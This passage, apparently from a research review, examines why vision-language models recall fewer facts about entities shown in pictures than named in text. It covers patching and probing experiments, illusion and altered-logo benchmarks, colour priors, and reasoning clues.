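Cohen and colleagues suspected that the models take so many layers to identify the entity that too few remain for recalling facts about it. To test this, they used activation patching on the three smaller LLaVA models, whose language models each have 32 layers.

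In the first experiment, the researchers gave a model two pictures in separate runs, for example one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and asked it to name the subject. At a chosen layer of the LeBron James run, they replaced the activations at all the image tokens with those from the Spotify run, then let the model continue. When they did this with different types of entity in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model always named the second entity if the swap was at any layer up to 14, and reliably named the first if it was after about layer 25.

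The original entity became the more common answer at layer 17 with SigLIP, layer 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 24 with CLIP. By then, most of the image information needed to answer the question had already passed to the question's tokens. The swap would give the same result if the image tokens contained LeBron James's identity at layer 3 and it passed to the question's tokens at layer 20, so this does not show that the model needed 20 layers to identify him.

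The second experiment tested this possibility by freezing the image tokens. The researchers copied these tokens' activations from an early layer into every following layer up to about layer 20, while still letting the question's tokens attend to them. If the model still named the entity, the frozen activations must already have contained enough information for the rest of the network to identify it.

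When the researchers froze the image tokens before the first layer, the model still named almost half of the entities with SigLIP and more than 30% with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed between 4 and 10 more layers to match the other two, and caught up when the freeze began at layer 13. The vision encoder's output was therefore sufficient for many entities. The failures are harder to interpret. Middle layers don't normally receive image tokens that look like the first layer's input, so the model may have failed to recognise some entities only because the intervention was unnatural.

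Cohen and colleagues then tested whether early identification leaves the model better able to recall facts. They compared entities that the model could still identify when freezing began at one of the first five layers with entities that needed more processing. With CLIP, replacing the name with a picture lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points for the early group and 15 for the late one. With SigLIP, the drops were about 18 and 17 points. The drop was therefore no smaller for entities identified early, although one would expect it to be if the problem were simply that the model had too few layers left to recall the facts.

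The loss was slightly smaller for the early group, however, as a share of the accuracy with names. It was about 41% against 45% for the late group with CLIP, and 44% against 50% with SigLIP. When given the names, the models answered more questions correctly about the early group (44% against 35% with CLIP), so they had more points to lose. On either measure, the two groups differ too little for early identification to be much of a remedy.

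To test when the question's tokens need access to the image, the researchers also blocked them from attending to it in every layer up to a chosen one. Given an image of LeBron James, LLaVA-1.5-7B still named him and gave his birthplace with the layers up to 10 blocked. With the layers up to 19 blocked, it described only a man with a basketball. It named him again at 22 but called him "Mike" at 29, so a single image is not enough to locate the change. Across many entities, blocking only the last third of the layers had little effect, while blocking the second half sharply reduced identification.

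### Facts that the picture cannot reach

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, explain the loss differently. In text, early MLPs at the last token of a name help retrieve facts about the entity. If the identity of an entity in a picture becomes available only in middle layers, those MLPs have already run, so the model might fail to recall the fact even with many layers left.

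They tested 14 vision-language models on questions about pictures from Wikipedia, again discarding the entities that a model failed to identify. They compared the accuracy of models built on an existing language model with that of the original language model, which received the entity's name. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. The table gives some of the results, including those from a second test in which the models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

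| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

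With 1,000 questions per model, a loss of two or three points could be chance, but the LLaVA models' losses of 11 to 18 points are too large for that. The pictures may not be responsible for all of this loss, because training a language model to accept images also changes its weights and may make it forget facts. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same model on both names and pictures.

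Venhoff and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each attention and MLP layer. In the original language models, patching mattered most in two places, the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same two places when given a picture, while the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt.

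The researchers then tried to supply what the LLaVA models were missing, using 100 questions per model that the original language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model got wrong. They recorded the outputs of the language model's early MLPs while it processed the entity's name, and inserted them into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

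The comparison favours the main method because the researchers chose each position by estimating where the patch would push the LLaVA model towards the language model's answer, which was always right for these questions. They also reported the range of layers that worked best. The inserted activations came from a model that had read the name, so they may have helped by clarifying the entity's identity as well as by supplying facts. The result supports a role for early MLPs, but the 35% probably overstates how much of the loss they explain.

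Venhoff and colleagues also used linear probes to find the layer at which information about the picture becomes available. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the question's tokens and trained a probe to predict what the picture showed. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in middle-to-late ones. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was high in all layers.

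However, the pictures showed 50 ImageNet classes, mostly kinds of animal or object. A probe that distinguishes one breed of dog from another does not show when a model distinguishes LeBron James from another basketball player. The probes also read the question's tokens rather than the image tokens, so they show when information reaches the question. Cohen and colleagues' freezing experiment suggests that the image tokens of a LLaVA model can contain an entity's identity much earlier.

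### Too few layers or the wrong ones

In both explanations, the identity reaches the question late, but the remedies differ. If the model has too few layers left, adding more after layer 20 should improve recall. If the relevant facts are stored in the first few MLPs, extra layers at the end would make little difference, and the identity would have to reach those MLPs.

The results for early-identified entities fit the second explanation somewhat better if the early MLPs cannot use the identity as the image tokens encode it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that they cannot, because image vectors point in very different directions from word vectors, with average absolute cosines of only 0.06 to 0.08. This evidence is weak because the vector for a picture of a dog should differ from the vectors for most words in the vocabulary, as the vector for the word "dog" does. The similarity between a picture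 and the few words that describe it would be more informative.

Another of their experiments fits poorly with both explanations. They copied the activations at the image tokens from later layers into earlier ones and ran the model again, which gave it more layers of processing and another pass through the early MLPs. This corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than inserting the language model's outputs at random positions did. The activations from later layers may still have been in a form the early MLPs could not use.

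Having a model write out its reasoning does not distinguish between the explanations either, because once it has written "LeBron James", it processes the name as text from the first layer and so regains both the early MLPs and the full depth of the network. Writing out the reasoning halved the loss in LLaVA-1.5-13B and removed it in Pixtral-12B, but did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Neither study shows which part of a model stores the link between a face and a name. The vision encoder might have learned LeBron James's face specifically, or it might describe all faces in the same general way, with the language model linking one description to his name. In either case, researchers could recover his name from the encoder's output. To distinguish these possibilities, they could train two encoders, one with pictures of him and one without, attach each to the same language model, and then train only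 the language model further. If both systems learned to name him equally well in new photographs, a general description of his face would be enough to recognise him.

### Classic illusions and their inverted versions

A model that recognises what a picture shows may answer questions about it from memory instead of checking the picture. Optical illusions are a convenient test because the standard answer is well known. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. A model trained on text about this illusion can answer "the same size" without comparing the circles.

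In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) created a test called VI-Probe from 27 such illusions. They changed each one so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by enlarging one of the central circles. They also made control versions of the original and changed pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. A model that misses the change in the control may have poor vision, while one that notices it only in the control is more likely to be relying on memory.

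They summarise the comparison as

$$R=\frac{\lvert \text{original illusion}-\text{inverted illusion}\rvert}{\lvert \text{original control}-\text{changed control}\rvert}$$

where each term is an accuracy. (The full formula adds 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) An answer counts as correct only if the model also answers the opposite question correctly, so it must both agree that the circles are the same size and deny that they differ. For GPT-5, the ratio is

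$$R=\frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}\approx1.97$$

The change therefore reduced GPT-5's accuracy almost twice as much in the illusions as in the controls. GPT-5 detected about half of the changes in the controls but hardly any in the illusions, which is good evidence that the familiar pattern influenced its answers.

| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Changed control | *R* |
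|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

A low ratio does not mean that a model has better vision. The seven Qwen models had ratios between 0.13 and 0.96, and the smallest model had the lowest ratio because it did badly almost everywhere. Its accuracy fell by 64 points in the controls but by only 8 points in the illusions, where it was already low. The model missed most changes even when there was no illusion, so weak vision better explains its low ratio.

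Claude Haiku 4.5 has a ratio almost as low as that of the smallest Qwen model, but it noticed most of the changes in the controls and about half of those in the illusions. Sun and colleagues describe it as relying on perception first. They can justify that description only from the separate accuracies, because the two models' ratios are so similar.

A ratio near 1 is also ambiguous. Sun and colleagues interpret it as competition between vision and memory, but a model that ignored the images could produce it too. In a typical illusion, the original targets are equal and the changed ones differ. A model that always answered "the same" would therefore score 100% on the originals and 0% on the changed pictures, with or without the illusion, and its ratio would be 1. Claude Opus 4.1 is clearly not such a model, since it detected about half of the changes in the controls, but we couldn't tell that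 from the ratio alone.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on inverted size illusions by 64 points but lowered its accuracy on the original illusions by 84 points. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the model can see the change. But a model that had started to compare the circles properly should have kept answering the original illusions correctly, so GPT-5 may largely have switched its default answer from "the same" to "different".

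VI-Probe measures only a model's answers, so it cannot show which layers are involved in memory or perception. Two models could give identical answers, and so have the same ratio, even if one retrieved the standard answer at layer 3 and the other at layer 25.

### Altered logos, animals and colours

Logos and flags are closer than optical illusions to what this report means by entities. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on national flags, and gave animals an extra leg. They also altered chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. Five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about the unaltered pictures, but only 17.05% of the questions about the altered ones. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures would have been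 right for the familiar versions.

The average includes the illusions, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was about 6% for logos, 9% for flags and 2% for animals. Some alterations were hard to see, and people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. The models did much worse on car badges than on the larger logos on shoes, so the size of the altered part probably mattered as well as its familiarity.

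Memory of the subject also cannot explain every error. Vo and colleagues drew new grids, which no model could have memorised, where the number of marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell. Accuracy for the odd cell was 22%, and 43% of the answers matched the number that would fit the surrounding pattern. Models therefore fill in an expected answer even when the expectation comes from the picture. To show that memory caused an error about the Adidas logo, researchers would need an equally regular invented logo for comparison.

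Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and halved the share of familiar answers. This suggests that the shoe or the animal's surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer, although a plain background may also make counting easier. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved much like the five main models. Models did better on the edited pictures in *CounterCount*, but the two sets of pictures differ too much to show whether models have improved.

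The models' vision encoders may contain the correct information even when the models answer incorrectly. A linear probe on such encoders achieved 95% accuracy at leg counting, which suggests that some models lose or override the correct count after the encoding stage. Because this kind of probe needs access to a model's activations, the result does not directly explain the failures of closed models such as GPT-4.1.

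Models follow the picture much more often when the altered property is easy to see. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured objects, such as turning a strawberry blue, and reversed the relative sizes of pairs of objects. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", all three models gave the colour in the picture more than 80% of the time. Their answers matched the picture about as often for the reversed sizes.

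The picture even influenced answers that should have come from memory. On questions such as what colour *most* strawberries are, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 87% with ordinary pictures to 47% with altered ones. On questions about size, it fell from 97% to 23%. These models relied on the picture when they should have used memory, which is the opposite of the problem in the models that miscounted stripes. A strawberry's colour is visible at a glance, whereas a model has to find and count every stripe on a logo, so the source a model relies on may depend on the strength of the visual evidence.

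Golovanevsky and colleagues also applied the logit lens. When asked what colour most strawberries are, LLaVA-Next often favoured the remembered colour first and the pictured colour only near the final layer, which reverses the usual assumption that perception comes before memory. This order was not a general rule, since the favoured answer changed at least once for 58% of the colour questions in LLaVA-Next, but for only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro, the third model. The lens can also miss visual information that earlier layers hold in another form.

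The researchers could control which source the models used. They averaged the difference between the activations for "this" and "most" questions and added it at the last token in a few middle-to-late layers. This changed the answer from the remembered colour to the pictured one in 90–94% of the cases where the model had originally given the wrong answer. The reverse change worked in only 46–57% of cases. The intervention shows where the choice between the two answers can be changed, but each answer could still originate in a much earlier layer.

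### Details that bring a name to mind

In more recent models that reason at length before they answer, failing to identify the entity seems to cause most errors. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B on 1,257 questions about entities in pictures. Another language model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer and judged that, on average, the tested models had mistaken the entity for a different one in 76.3% of the errors. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

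Multiplying the two figures suggests that in roughly 65% of all errors, the model had stored the fact but did not recognise the entity. This is consistent with the earlier studies, which discarded unidentified entities before measuring recall. These models can also output a name before retrieving the fact, which should reduce the loss after identification.

Min and colleagues found that successful reasoning often includes a distinctive detail. In a painting of two bearded men, for example, a pair of keys identifies one of them as Saint Peter. To test whether such clues matter, they took questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They inserted a sentence into a failed attempt just before the model first proposed a wrong entity, then let the model continue. A clue raised the rate of correct answers by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a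 general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. When they inserted the sentence after the model had proposed the wrong entity, a clue still raised the rate by 7.2 points, but a description did not help.

The researchers kept a clue only if another language model could name the entity from it without seeing the picture. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the clue's text rather than from better use of the picture. Running the same models with the clue but no picture would show how much. Some clues also require the model to recognise another entity. In one example, the model identifies Syracuse University by recognising the Carrier Dome, a stadium.

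Identifying Saint Peter by his keys can combine perceptual and memorised processing. Recognising a key is a general ability that works in any painting, while connecting keys with Saint Peter depends on what the model learned about him. The keys can also act as a shortcut, like the football shirt in the earlier Messi example. Editing a painting so that another saint holds the keys would test whether the model uses anything else to identify the figure.

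Min and colleagues then trained two Qwen3.5 models to mention such clues, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. Average accuracy at naming entities rose from 32.6% to 34.5% in the smaller model and from 35.6% to 37.7% in the larger one. Rewarding only correct answers gave 33.8% and 36.8%, so the clues added less than one point. The training pictures included none of the entities in the test, so the models must have improved by making better use of what they had already stored.

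The larger model also became more consistent with training. It named the entity correctly in all eight attempts for 693 of 2,264 pictures before training and for 794 afterwards. A model may therefore have learned a person's face even if it fails to name them once, and it may name them once but fail when the question changes. Researchers who sort entities into recognised and unrecognised should ask several times, using the same kind of question they use to test recall.
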